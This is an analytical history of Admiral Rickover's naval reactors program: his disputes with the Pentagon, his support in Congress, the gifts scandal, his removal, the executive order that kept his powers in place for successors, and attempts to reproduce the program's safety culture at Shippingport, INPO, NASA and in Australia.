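Critics also accuse Rickover of blocking better submarines. The main test case is the Los Angeles class, a fast attack submarine he began promoting in 1964.

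The Pentagon preferred to study the Soviet threat and the available technology before choosing a design, a process it called concept formulation. This would have given Rickover much less influence. Its planners wanted a submarine that would be smaller, quieter, faster and cheaper than his, with a smaller crew. In December 1967 a Pentagon official wrote that money for Rickover's submarine would go to "the wrong boat, at the wrong time, for the wrong reasons." According to the Naval Submarine League, designers at Electric Boat also studied an X-shaped stern, weapons carried outside the hull, and a submarine without the usual tower on top. The Navy didn't use some of these ideas.

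In early January 1968 Rickover learned that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had rejected his submarine design. Two days later, a Soviet submarine following the nuclear carrier Enterprise proved much faster than American intelligence had thought. Rickover and his staff took the news to friendly committees in Congress. At his suggestion, the Chief of Naval Operations also set up a panel of experienced nuclear submarine officers, many of whom Rickover had presumably accepted into the program himself. The panel backed his design, and the Pentagon gave in that June.

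To make the submarine faster, the panel cut weight, so it could not dive as deep as the previous class. The designers hoped to fix the depth problem later but never did. Critics also said the submarine was too large, too noisy and too expensive, according to the Submarine Force Museum.

Rickover's best defense is that the rival design existed only on paper. It needed two reactors of a type that had not yet been to sea, lighter gears under greater stress, and propellers turning in opposite directions, which had already failed on another submarine. In this it resembled the academic reactors he had mocked in 1953. But an established office can always make this objection to a newcomer's design, and sometimes the office will be wrong.

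Later evidence favors Rickover, though not conclusively. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on United States Nuclear-Powered Attack Submarine Program* (1979) says Navy studies found the Los Angeles class more cost-effective than slower submarines. The Navy could have bought four slower submarines for the price of three Los Angeles submarines, but would have needed more than four to do the same work. However, the chairman of the subcommittee that wrote the report had championed Title VIII, and Rickover was one of the subcommittee's witnesses. The slower submarines were also based on an older class, so the studies did not compare Rickover's design with the one the Pentagon had wanted in 1968.

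Rickover seems to have been willing to try new machinery if his own office was in charge of it. In the same years he fought for a submarine with electric drive, which promised to be quieter, though Pentagon officials doubted it. He also fought for one whose reactor could cool itself without large pumps, which he liked mainly because it was simpler.

The Pentagon was not a reliable judge either. In 1967 its analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would lose about 25 submarines for every one the United States lost, so McNamara planned to stop building attack submarines after four more. If Rickover had obeyed, the Navy might have had no new attack submarines to match the faster Soviet ones.

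The Trident missile submarine is perhaps a better example of what worried his critics. Duncan says Rickover had little interest in it until he realized it was likely to go ahead. At the time he was developing a very powerful reactor and had no ship to put it in. He argued that the extra power would help a heavy submarine stop an accidental descent, and a panel of submarine officers agreed that speed was important for safety. But it is hard to tell how much he was thinking of the submarine's needs and how much he wanted a use for his reactor. The Navy compromised on a smaller reactor than he had proposed.

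### Friends in Congress

Rickover could win such arguments because Congress protected him. By 1953 the Navy had twice passed him over for promotion, which would have forced him to retire. That year the Senate held up the promotions of other officers until the Navy reconsidered. Congress also secured his later promotions and kept him in his job after he passed the normal retirement age in 1964.

This let him work openly against his superiors' plans. In March 1967 a Senate committee approved two gas-turbine destroyers that the Navy had requested. Rickover then had breakfast with Mendel Rivers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and agreed to testify. Nitze worried that the testimony would endanger the destroyers. Rickover answered that Rivers had asked for his personal views and he would have to give them. The House committee replaced the destroyers with nuclear ships. When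 the administration was slow to order them, Rivers threatened to block every major weapons purchase the following year.

Rickover thought he was helping Congress do its job. The Constitution gives Congress the power to provide a navy, and it cannot use that power well if it hears only what the administration wants it to hear. In a 1974 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he argued that the Navy had its five nuclear surface ships only because Congress had pushed for them. Rivers and his colleagues were also experienced politicians with views of their own, and Rickover did not control them.

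Few members of Congress could judge Rickover's technical claims. Congresswoman Patricia Schroeder once asked how they were supposed to decide between experts. Rickover told her to look at a witness's qualifications and record, but added that an expert in one field might not be an expert in another.

Rickover's record with reactors did not make him a reliable forecaster of shipyard schedules, but his supporters sometimes deferred to him on them anyway. In 1972, when the Senate debated whether to delay the Trident submarine, Senator Strom Thurmond said that Rickover believed in the faster schedule and asked, "who is there to contradict him?" The Senate rejected the delay by 47 votes to 39. The first Trident submarine arrived about two and a half years late and cost 50 percent more than planned. Rickover was not solely at fault, since Duncan blames inflation, labor trouble and mistakes by the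 contractor and the government, among other things.

### The gifts

For 16 years Rickover also accepted presents from General Dynamics, the company that owned Electric Boat. The Navy valued them at $68,703 in a 1985 report, according to Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover*. They included diamond earrings and a jade pendant worth $1,125, cleaning for his suits, and 504 chauffeured trips. He also had a standing request for 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish at each submarine launch. Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* describes him taking a gold tie clasp that an employee was wearing and leaving his own cheap one in exchange.

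Rickover had demanded some of the gifts. Time reported testimony that General Dynamics charged the government for the jewelry, which went to his wife. In May 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman put a letter of censure in Rickover's record. The Navy fined the company $676,283, almost ten times the value of the gifts.

Both Rickover and General Dynamics said the gifts had not influenced his decisions, and his conduct supports their claim. In *"60 Minutes" Interview by Diane Sawyer*, Sawyer opens by remarking that the company seemed to have wasted its money, because Rickover had "declared war" on it and accused it of trying to cheat the government. Lehman, who had pushed Rickover into retirement, at first dismissed the gifts as "little trinkets."

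The affair still reflects badly on how the program worked. Rickover chose the heads of his field offices carefully so that they would not grow too friendly with contractors. An inspector who asked a shipyard for jewelry would probably have lost his job. Rickover got away with it for 16 years, presumably because nobody at headquarters could stop him.

### Did safety need an autocrat?

Beach thought even Rickover's faults helped the program succeed. But Rickover also understood reactors, had the authority to stop work, and stayed for more than three decades. Any of these could explain the safety record at least as well as his temper.

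In 1959, David Leighton, who supervised nuclear work at the Mare Island shipyard in California, found cracks in the hull welds of a new submarine. The yard's inspectors had passed the welds, and the hull was not Leighton's responsibility, but he told Rickover anyway. Rickover insisted on an inspection of the hull around the reactor compartment, although workers had to take apart some of the reactor plant to reach it. He then had every weld in that section replaced. In the rest of the submarine, the yard checked only a sample of the welds and repaired the bad ones it found.

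Rickover did not need to frighten anyone to get bad welds repaired. Leighton had to recognize a bad weld and be willing to report it, and Rickover had to understand the danger and have the power to order expensive repairs.

Being feared may have helped him keep good people, though. In 1959 Westinghouse moved several key engineers from the Bettis laboratory to space projects without telling him. The company backed down when he protested, but he still took an important new reactor away from Bettis and gave it to Knolls. This was harsh, since Bettis had worked on the reactor for three years, but it also warned the companies running the two laboratories not to treat the program's experts as available for other projects. A more polite director could have written the same condition into a contract, but he might not have enforced it.

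The program's rule that engineers must voice their disagreements can support either side of the argument about Rickover's leadership. A simple autocrat would have had no use for dissent, and Duncan says that engineers could change Rickover's mind on technical questions, though it might take a long struggle. Rickover also wanted their technical advice kept separate from concerns about cost and schedule, which he would weigh himself. The program's safety therefore depended partly on people telling him he was wrong.

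But an organization also needs such a rule more if its people are afraid to speak. Beach says that Rickover claimed to enjoy professional argument, but that naval officers and company executives who forgot who had the final word could lose their jobs. Beach and Duncan may both be right, because Duncan is mainly describing headquarters engineers who had earned Rickover's trust over many years, while Beach is describing people outside that group. But a captain or a shipyard manager is often the first to learn of a fault, and so most needs to feel safe reporting it.

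The rule also gave engineers no way to say that Rickover had become too old to run sea trials, though they could write a dissent about a technical detail such as a valve seal. In July 1981, when he was 81, he directed a test maneuver during the sea trials of the submarine USS La Jolla. The crew briefly lost control, and the submarine went deeper than planned.

The program's record after Rickover left is the strongest evidence that safety did not need an autocrat. When he left in January 1982, the program had completed only about 2,300 of its 7,600 reactor-years. About 70 percent of its accident-free record therefore came under his successors, who had much of his authority but served limited terms. SUBSAFE's clean record also suggests that a safety program can do well without one person in charge of everything.

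Rickover's successors inherited his designs, his staff and his standards, so their record doesn't prove that a gentler person could have built the program. In the early 1950s, before Nautilus had gone to sea, the Navy was ready to retire him. An officer with the same knowledge but less willingness to make enemies might have accepted retirement.

Of these drawbacks, his alliances in Congress are the hardest to separate from safety. They let him overrule his superiors on which ships to buy, but they also kept him in his job long enough to enforce his standards. It is much less clear how the humiliating interviews or the gifts made any reactor safer.

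## How did the program outlast Rickover?

Rickover held his post for more than 33 years, partly through friends in Congress. The government removed him in January 1982 and the next day wrote most of his powers into an executive order, so that his successors could keep those powers without relying on friends in Congress.

### The removal

On July 27, 1981, Rickover directed an emergency stop during the sea trials of the submarine USS La Jolla. *Sea Trials* (theleansubmariner, 2019) describes this test. The submarine runs underwater at full speed for several hours, and then the crew suddenly puts the engines into full reverse. Unless someone then shuts the steam throttle in time, the submarine begins to move backward, which attack submarines of the period could not do safely.

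Senior officers had known for years that Rickover liked to wait too long. Thunman and Wass (2015) discuss the problem in an oral history of Vice Admiral Ron Thunman, who headed submarine warfare at the Pentagon when Rickover left. As a captain, Thunman had sailed with Rickover on the trials of USS Drum, under orders not to let the submarine go backward. He set up a direct line to the sailor at the throttle and warned the crew that anyone who ignored his order to shut the throttle would face a court-martial. When the submarine started to move backward, Thunman gave the order, and Rickover walked past and called him "Chicken!"

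This safeguard was weak because it depended on a junior officer's willingness to overrule Rickover. When the crew briefly lost control of the submarine La Jolla, officials blamed Rickover's handling of the test.

Navy Secretary John Lehman already wanted him out. Lehman later wrote that Rickover's grip on the Navy was greatly harming it, and that a "cult" around him was holding back its recovery. Rickover was also resisting a settlement with General Dynamics. Lehman objected to Rickover's age, his power and one badly run sea trial, not to any fault in the reactors.

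Rickover was far past retirement age and had stayed only because presidents kept extending his service, two years at a time, so Lehman did not have to dismiss him. In November 1981, days before the Navy commissioned its first Trident missile submarine, Lehman recommended that Rickover retire, according to TIME's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor*. President Reagan agreed, and Rickover's last extension ran out on January 31, 1982, The New York Review of Books reported. Rickover said he learned the news from his wife, who had heard it on the radio.

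Rickover told Thunman that "Industry got me" and asked him to pass this on to every submarine admiral. Thunman was a protégé who admired Rickover and thought he probably owed him his job, but he put the Navy first and refused, because he considered spreading the message disloyal to it. He promised only to tell the story privately.

Three days before he left, Rickover told a congressional committee that nuclear ships were a necessary evil because reactors create radiation, and that if it were up to him, "I would sink them all." This is consistent with how he ran the program, even though it sounds like a rejection of his life's work. Someone who sees reactors as a danger the country must tolerate will probably be strict about them. Houston, who is much prouder of the ships, still calls naval nuclear propulsion an "unforgiving technology."

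### What the executive order protects

Executive Order 12344 took effect on February 1, 1982. Its stated purpose was to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices." The text, which the Reagan Library (1982) publishes, does not give a reason for each provision, but it is fairly easy to see what could go wrong without them:

| Provision | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| One director for both the Navy and the Department of Energy units | The two units disagree and nobody can settle it |
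| Technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion | The director cannot judge the engineering |
| Nomination to full admiral, a four-star rank, if the director is a naval officer | Higher-ranking officers press the director to cut corners |
| A term of eight years | The director leaves before the results of a decision appear |
| Agreement of both secretaries to end or extend the term | One secretary, angry about a late ship, removes the director |
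| Direct access to both secretaries, and a direct line to the Chief of Naval Operations | Officials in between soften or block bad news |
| Direct access to everyone who supervises, operates or maintains the plants | Captains and contractors keep problems to themselves |
| Control of training, and concurrence in choosing and assigning people | The Navy fills reactor jobs with whoever is available |
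| Power to set and enforce safety standards | Another office relaxes them to save time or money |

The eight-year term gives less protection than it seems. Both secretaries serve the president, who could presumably get them to agree to remove a director. The order also puts no limit on extensions, so another director could in principle stay for 33 years, as Rickover did.

The order preserved the program's freedom from outside regulators along with its good habits. It also put the director in charge of the program's security and public information, so the official responsible for reactor safety controls much of what the public can learn about it.

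A president can cancel an executive order by signing another. Congress removed that option for this order on October 19, 1984, with a law under which its provisions "remain in force until changed by law" (Justia, *2012 US Code*, 2012). Congress also kept the order in force when it created the National Nuclear Security Administration.

The latest change came on December 18, 2025, when Congress repealed the 1984 provision and put a similar one in the part of the federal code that covers the armed forces, according to Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*. The order did not change, so the director kept the same powers. Houston was still director in December 2026.

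### The directors since 1982

| Director | Took office | Time in office |
|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 | 6.7 years |
| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 | 7.9 years |
| Frank Bowman | September 1996 | 8.1 years |
| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 | 8.0 years |
| John Richardson | November 2012 | 2.8 years |
| James Caldwell | August 2015 | 8.4 years |
| William Houston | January 2024 | 2.9 years by December 2026 |

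All seven of Rickover's successors were admirals who had commanded nuclear submarines, although the executive order governing the program also allows a civilian director. Rickover was an engineer whose only ship command was a minesweeper. A former submarine captain is perhaps more likely to notice when a rule that protects the reactor endangers the ship, as may have happened on Thresher. But because he has spent much of his career at sea, he probably depends more on the engineers at headquarters than Rickover did.

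Four of the six directors who have left served about eight years. Richardson, the main exception, left in August 2015 after less than three years to become Chief of Naval Operations, so the order did not keep him in the job for the full term. In 2014 he had promised reforms after the Charleston cheating scandal, and Caldwell had to find out whether they worked.

Richardson's promotion could also affect how later directors behave. A director who hopes to lead the Navy, rather than retire from the job, has a reason to keep his superiors happy and may be less willing to keep a ship in port. There is no sign that Richardson went easy on anyone, and the program had no reactor accident after he left. One short term probably does little damage if the engineers stay, but several short terms in a row would be riskier.

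The power to extend a term proved useful at the next handover, because without an extension the program might have had only an acting head. Houston's nomination went to the Senate in May 2023, while one senator was blocking all military promotions, and the Senate took about six months to confirm him, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. Randall's *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command* (2024) reports that Caldwell stayed almost five months beyond his eight years, until Houston relieved him on January 10, 2024.

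### How the knowledge passed on

McKee took over a headquarters full of Rickover's long-serving staff, who could teach newcomers how the program worked. The program also promoted many of its later leaders from within.

That direct link is now almost gone. An engineer who joined at 22 in Rickover's last month would be about 67 today. Caldwell and Richardson graduated from the Naval Academy in 1981 and 1982, around the time of Rickover's last interviews. The program had no director who certainly joined after Rickover left until 2024, when Houston, who became an officer in 1990, took over.

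Written requirements preserve some of what people forget. NASA described a loop in which experience with working reactors changes the technical requirements, which then shape the next design. Suppose a pipe cracks at a sharp bend after ten years at sea. Engineers repair it, find that the bend was too tight, and change the specification. An engineer designing a plant 20 years later will draw a gentler bend without having heard of the crack. By 2003 the requirements drew on 5,400 reactor-years of experience.

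The weakness of this method is that a designer who doesn't know about the crack may see no point in the rule. If a gentler bend takes up scarce space, he may ask to drop the rule. The program's "Why?" documents help because he can read the original reason and judge whether it still applies.

Some skills are hard to write down, and people lose them without practice. Repeated training maintains these skills for common tasks, but it is harder to stay practiced at refueling an old class of submarine. Houston told senators in April 2026 that the program had recently refueled two Los Angeles-class submarines, USS Cheyenne and USS Hampton, after nearly 15 years without refueling any of that class. The new cores had been in storage for several decades.

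This is good evidence that the program can retain a rare skill, since many of the people who did the previous refueling had presumably moved on. But Houston was asking for money at the time, and his statement omits how long the work took and what mistakes people made.

### Did the culture survive?

Many of Rickover's practices outlasted him. In 2003, 21 years after he left, headquarters still used the pink copies, the regular letters and written concurrence. Houston says he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself. But these practices are easier to observe than the attitudes behind them. A director can keep up the interviews out of tradition, and an engineer can sign a letter without reading it properly.

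The Navy's reactors kept a clean accident record under Rickover's successors, but the program's culture may not be the main reason. American civilian plants have not had a core melt since 1979 either, and they have different owners, different crews and an outside regulator.

Mature technology is the obvious alternative explanation for the program's record. By 1982 engineers had been building pressurized water reactors for three decades and had found many of the early faults. Longer-lasting cores also meant that shipyards had to open reactors less often. The civilian comparison doesn't rule out culture, because the power companies also tightened their practices after Three Mile Island. Good equipment also needs people to maintain it. In the program's 2025 overview, the former director Donald attributes the record to "day-by-day, hour-by-hour" work that has to continue, though a former director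 is likely to favor that explanation.

The false records on the Hampton and the cheating on the Memphis and at Charleston are the clearest signs of trouble since 1982. They show that the culture failed in places, but not that it had declined, because nobody knows how common cheating was in Rickover's day. Workers at Electric Boat were faking weld reports while he was in charge.

More recent welding problems are weaker evidence. In 2024 the Navy was reviewing at least 23 ships for faulty shipyard welds and had found them on three (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work*). The Navy said the welds were not on parts that affected the ships' safety. The problems may reflect the state of the shipyards, but they reveal little about the reactor program.

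Staffing is perhaps a bigger worry. Houston told the senators that it was increasingly hard to attract well-qualified people, because employers throughout the economy want them. Many of the program's important buildings also date from the late 1940s. He had an obvious reason to stress both problems in a budget hearing, but the staffing problem is serious if he is right. The program can replace old buildings if it has enough money. If engineers start leaving after five years, fewer people will remember why a rule exists, and junior engineers will have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

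The Columbia class should test the culture better than the older ships do, because its technology is less mature. These missile submarines will have electric drive and a new reactor core meant to last more than 40 years, and the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program expects them to begin patrols in 2031. New machinery usually has faults that nobody predicted. If sailors and engineers report them early, and headquarters accepts delays to fix them, that will be stronger evidence that Rickover's habits survived than another decade without an accident on the older ships.

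## Has the safety culture been reproduced elsewhere?

Maintaining a safety culture in the office that created it is probably easier than building it somewhere new. In May 1979 Rickover told Congress that people had asked him for years how he ran his program, and were always disappointed to learn he had no simple gimmick. He recalled an admiral whose oil-burning ships kept breaking down and who asked for a copy of one naval reactors procedure for spotting faulty equipment. The procedure did not solve his problem. Rickover said that each part of the program depended on all the others, so nobody could keep the parts they liked and discard the ones that were "too hard."

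If he was right, partial copies should fail. Several organizations have tried partial copies, and the results are mixed.

### Two theories of accidents

Researchers disagree about whether organizations can learn to run dangerous technology safely. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company, all of which had far fewer accidents than one would expect from such dangerous work. The group called them high-reliability organizations. These organizations trained constantly, kept backups and studied small errors. In an emergency, the person who knew most made the decision, regardless of rank. On this view, other organizations could learn to do the same.

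The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody predicted. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. His leading example was Three Mile Island:

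1. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let some of it out, and the reactor scrammed.
2. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.
3. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Steam formed in the reactor and pushed up the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. This made it look as if the reactor had too much water.
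4. The operators cut back the emergency cooling. The core boiled dry, and about half of it melted.

All four operators on duty when the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began had served in the nuclear Navy. Their training had stressed that they must not let the pressurizer fill completely, which is usually good advice but was disastrous in this case. Employing veterans of Rickover's program was therefore not enough to prevent the accident.

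Perrow also thought that such systems have contradictory requirements. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures that everyone follows without argument. Naval Reactors' rule that operators must follow the procedure or stop is an attempt to avoid this conflict. A defender of Perrow could answer that naval reactors are less tightly coupled than most dangerous machines, since they usually give people a long time to respond. If so, the Navy's safety record may owe more to its reactors than to its organization, and another organization that copied only the culture would benefit much less.

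The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls in what had looked like a hard case for Perrow, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, thinking that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway.

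Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better than high reliability theory did. He also found that organizations had often covered up their mistakes or drawn the wrong lessons from them, which is a reason to doubt that they will learn. Yet the weapons did not go off, which a believer in high reliability could attribute to the safeguards and Perrow could attribute to luck.

Engineers have criticized both high-reliability research and Perrow's theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the conclusions of high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, partly because the researchers confuse reliability with safety. The light at Three Mile Island was reliable, because it did what its designers intended, but it misled the operators. Perrow's theory, by contrast, is too pessimistic.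 A light that showed the valve's actual position could have been designed, and it would have removed one dangerous interaction.

This criticism is persuasive and fits Rickover's emphasis on design. Both theories are also very hard to refute. The Berkeley group picked organizations that already had good records, so it could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Perrow did not say how often accidents should happen, so 7,600 reactor-years without one do not prove him wrong. The attempts to copy the Navy at least test more directly whether an organization can learn.

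### Shippingport

Rickover himself made the earliest attempt to reproduce the safety culture elsewhere. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission put him in charge of building the Shippingport power station, over the objections of officials who feared he would leave industry no room. The government would own the reactor, and a private utility, Duquesne Light, would run it. Duquesne picked operators from its own staff, and they trained at the Bettis laboratory and on the Nautilus prototype.

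Duquesne expected to take over as soon as the station was ready to make electricity. Rickover wanted more control until the reactor had passed its tests. He pointed to the October 1957 accident at the Windscale reactor in England, which British investigators blamed partly on the staff's errors of judgment. Duquesne's chairman, Philip Fleger, resented the suggestion that his company could not be trusted.

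On the night of December 17, 1957, when the turbine was up to speed and ready to connect to the grid, Rickover refused to go on until Duquesne agreed that a government representative with authority to shut down the reactor would always be present. Duquesne's people worried that this person would ignore the needs of their network. The two sides settled the argument by appointing Donald Iselin, a naval officer whom both trusted, and the station connected to the grid the next day.

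The arrangement lasted for a quarter of a century. According to Duncan, Rickover thought the representative needed competence, independence and authority.

The station ran well. Three people responsible for it told a 1961 conference that there had been no operating hazards, although three coolant pumps had failed in four years and some steam generators had needed changes. They were not neutral observers, but they volunteered the failures.

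Other utilities were less likely to follow the example. John McCone, the commission's chairman, toured Rickover's sites in September 1958 and admired the work, but he thought the methods were too elaborate and expensive for industry to adopt. He also thought many companies were investing heavily in nuclear power without understanding it, hoping that technical progress would rescue them.

Rickover shared a good deal. His office published technical manuals, and in 1959 the commission opened a reactor operators' school at Shippingport that admitted foreigners. But he would not give the rest of the commission's reactor division free access to his laboratories and prototypes, because he thought visitors would interrupt the work. Outsiders could therefore read his specifications but seldom saw how his engineers argued about them.

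Shippingport shows that a private company could run a reactor under naval supervision. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could reproduce the culture without Rickover, who led the project, or without the government, which paid for most of the reactor.

### Milton Shaw's reactor division

Milton Shaw tried to run a civilian program in the naval style without Rickover. Shaw had spent eleven years at Naval Reactors and worked on Nautilus and the carrier Enterprise. From 1964 to 1973 he directed the Atomic Energy Commission's civilian reactor development, including its safety research.

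Like Rickover, Shaw believed in central technical direction and in concentrating on a few designs. He ended work on the molten salt reactor, which dissolves its fuel in hot liquid salt, in favor of his sodium-cooled breeder. Critics accused him of diverting money from water-reactor safety research to pay for it. In 1973 the commission's new head, Dixy Lee Ray, moved to separate safety work from reactor development, and Shaw resigned in protest.

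Shaw had kept safety and development in one office, as Rickover did, but Rickover's office was also responsible for its reactors at sea. Utilities ran the power stations whose safety Shaw's division was supposed to study, so an accident at a water-cooled reactor would not involve one of the division's own. The division therefore had much less reason to spend money on problems with water-cooled reactors than on its own breeder.

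Shaw also had less control over his laboratories than Rickover had. Early in the Nautilus project, Argonne National Laboratory would not accept Rickover's technical direction, according to the Naval Submarine League, so he gradually moved its work to Bettis, which worked only for him. Shaw had to deal with large laboratories that had their own scientific ambitions and other sources of support. It is hard to say how much of his failure was due to his methods and how much to the difficulty of the breeder, but giving a Rickover protégé money and authority was clearly not enough to prevent it.

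### After Three Mile Island

When Congress asked Rickover for advice in 1979, he declined to judge the Three Mile Island accident. He said that not all the facts were known, that naval and civilian plants differed in important ways, and that a government employee should not comment while lawsuits over who would pay were possible. He described his own program instead and said he did not claim its methods were the only way.

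Hendrie (1979), the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), thanked him for a copy of the statement and called the section on operator training especially helpful. NRC staff compared naval training with the industry's. Utilities hired operators from coal and oil plants, from government reactors and "off-the-street," whereas the Navy put all its recruits through the same schools. A later NRC review also covered maintenance workers, supervisors and senior managers, and recommended changes to government rules and industry practices.

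The industry did not follow all of Rickover's advice. He told Congress that beginners had to learn on a real reactor, because people who trained on a simulator would expect their mistakes to have no consequences. Utilities could not let students practice on a billion-dollar power station, so they built simulators that reproduced their own control rooms. Operators could use these to practice handling accidents that would be too dangerous to cause on a real plant. The Navy now uses simulators alongside real reactors, so training beginners only on real reactors was probably one part of the program that others could safely change.

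In 1979 the industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and set standards for every American nuclear plant. One reason was that the type of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had already stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The Davis-Besse operators noticed in time, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island. INPO circulates reports of such events, much as Naval Reactors does.

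INPO's first head was Dennis Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of Nautilus, according to the American Nuclear Society. By INPO's 35th year, six of its seven chief executives had experience in the Navy's nuclear program, the Naval Submarine League reports. Many hundreds of others left the program in the years after the Three Mile Island accident, some of them eager to share Rickover's training with the civilian industry.

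Rickover's program put one organization in charge of its reactors, but INPO does not design reactors, choose their crews or have the power to shut them down. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, grade each plant and report to the company's chief executive. The grades are confidential, but other chief executives hear about them, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Companies accept this because another meltdown anywhere could ruin all of them, and the NRC can still shut a plant down.

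American plants do run much better than they used to. In 1980 the typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in a year of operation. By 2000 it typically went a whole year without doing so. Output also rose, but much later:

| Year | Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 65% |
| 1980 | 56% |
| 1985 | 58% |
| 1990 | 66% |
| 2000 | 88% |

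Unexpected shutdowns are a better measure of safety than output, because each one means something went wrong. Output mostly measures business success, and a company can raise it by putting off repairs. Output was barely higher in 1990 than in the year before the accident, so INPO either took more than a decade to have its full effect or was not the main cause of the later increase. The NRC had also tightened its rules at the same time, companies had gained experience, and competition in the 1990s gave them a strong reason to keep their plants running.

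The accident record is also inconclusive. American power companies had roughly 500 reactor-years of experience before Three Mile Island and have had well over 4,000 since, without another core melt. Even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a one in ten chance that a single accident would fall in that early period.

INPO's inspections also have limits. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage, which had been growing for years.

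Even so, INPO is probably the best evidence that other organizations can learn some of the Navy's habits. When a senator asked Rickover in 1982 whether companies could operate civilian plants safely, he answered, "Absolutely, sir," according to Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover’s Final Testimony to Congress*.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA began studying the Navy in August 2002, and the team delivered an interim report on submarine safety that December. NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia six weeks later, so the shuttle program had no time to act on the report.

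In the July 2003 report, NASA suggested stronger independent engineering and safety offices and the borrowing of particular practices from Naval Reactors, rather than copying the whole program. The practices included better safety training and new forums where engineers could air disagreements. NASA also suggested making named people responsible for preserving knowledge of critical materials and manufacturing methods. Rickover had warned that selected parts like these would not work by themselves.

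After the Columbia accident, NASA wanted measurable progress in its culture within six months and broad change within three years. It hired a consulting firm, BST, which surveyed staff at all 11 NASA sites. About 45 percent of NASA's own employees replied. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) found that, a year after the accident, relations between colleagues were among the strongest the firm had seen, but people were still not fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. In some places managers had given the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that they did not want to hear about problems.

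NASA's engineers got along well and were proud of their work, but this did not make it much easier to report bad news to their superiors. BST also warned against treating culture as a list of projects to finish, and speculated that this was why the improvements after the Challenger accident had not lasted. BST had an interest in saying the problem was deep, because it was proposing its own three-year program, but the loss of a second shuttle in similar circumstances supports the warning.

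NASA did change some of its structure. It opened an independent engineering and safety center in 2003 and gave engineers outside the shuttle program authority over technical requirements. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety formally objected to launching the next shuttle because they still worried about foam breaking off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, listened to their objections and decided to launch, and the crew returned safely.

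This is close to how Naval Reactors is supposed to handle a dissent, though it may look like a failure to listen. Before the Challenger launch, the engineers' objections never reached the officials who made the final decision.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia and NASA lost no more crews, but this is very weak evidence that safety had improved. NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

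### The Energy Department

Naval Reactors is part of the Department of Energy, so the department already had a model in-house. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2004) still voted unanimously in May of that year to recommend better oversight of the department's other dangerous nuclear work. The board was concerned that the department was emphasizing production more, losing technical knowledge among its senior people and weakening its central oversight.

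Naval Reactors is also part of the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons. In February 2004, NNSA reviewed the report on the Columbia accident and found that its own problems were evidently similar to NASA's (NNSA, 2004). It noted that cutting staff, contracting out work and letting safety jobs lose prestige could erode technical ability.

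The department accepted the board's recommendation within two months but took much longer to carry it out. According to the Department of Energy, the board did not close the matter until May 2014, and even then it demanded a further report on how well the department could oversee safety. Naval Reactors was part of the same department, but its habits had evidently not spread to the rest of it.

Officials from Naval Reactors had told the board in 2003 that their lessons might not transfer, because other organizations had different missions, cultures, leaders and experience. They explained that the program mostly hired engineers straight out of college to teach them to be skeptical from the start. The rest of the department and NASA both had to change the habits of thousands of people who already worked there.

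### Australia

Australia is trying to make a more complete copy by importing the reactors, the training and some of the experience together. Under AUKUS, a 2021 agreement with the United States and Britain, it plans to buy at least three Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, whose reactors will arrive with their fuel sealed inside. Australian sailors already attend the American nuclear schools and serve on American submarines.

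Australia has not copied the American program's freedom from outside regulation. A law passed in 2024 created a naval nuclear safety regulator outside the navy's chain of command, although the regulator still answers to the defense minister. If the arrangement works, it will weaken the argument that a separate regulator makes engineers less careful. But nobody can judge whether it works yet, because as of 2026 Australia has no nuclear submarine of its own.

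### When copying seems to work

Shippingport and INPO are the two cases with the best claim to success. Both involved water-cooled reactors, so much of what naval engineers knew about pumps, valves and steam generators still applied. In both cases, experienced naval people worked alongside the civilian operators for decades. People outside the plant could also put real pressure on its managers. At Shippingport this was the government's representative, and in INPO's case it was rival executives, insurers and the NRC.

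Naval experience by itself did not help much. Shaw and the operators at Three Mile Island both had plenty of it. Shaw also had authority, but that was not enough either. He lacked the strong reason to care about the plants' safety that Duquesne and the members of INPO had, since they would suffer if a plant failed.

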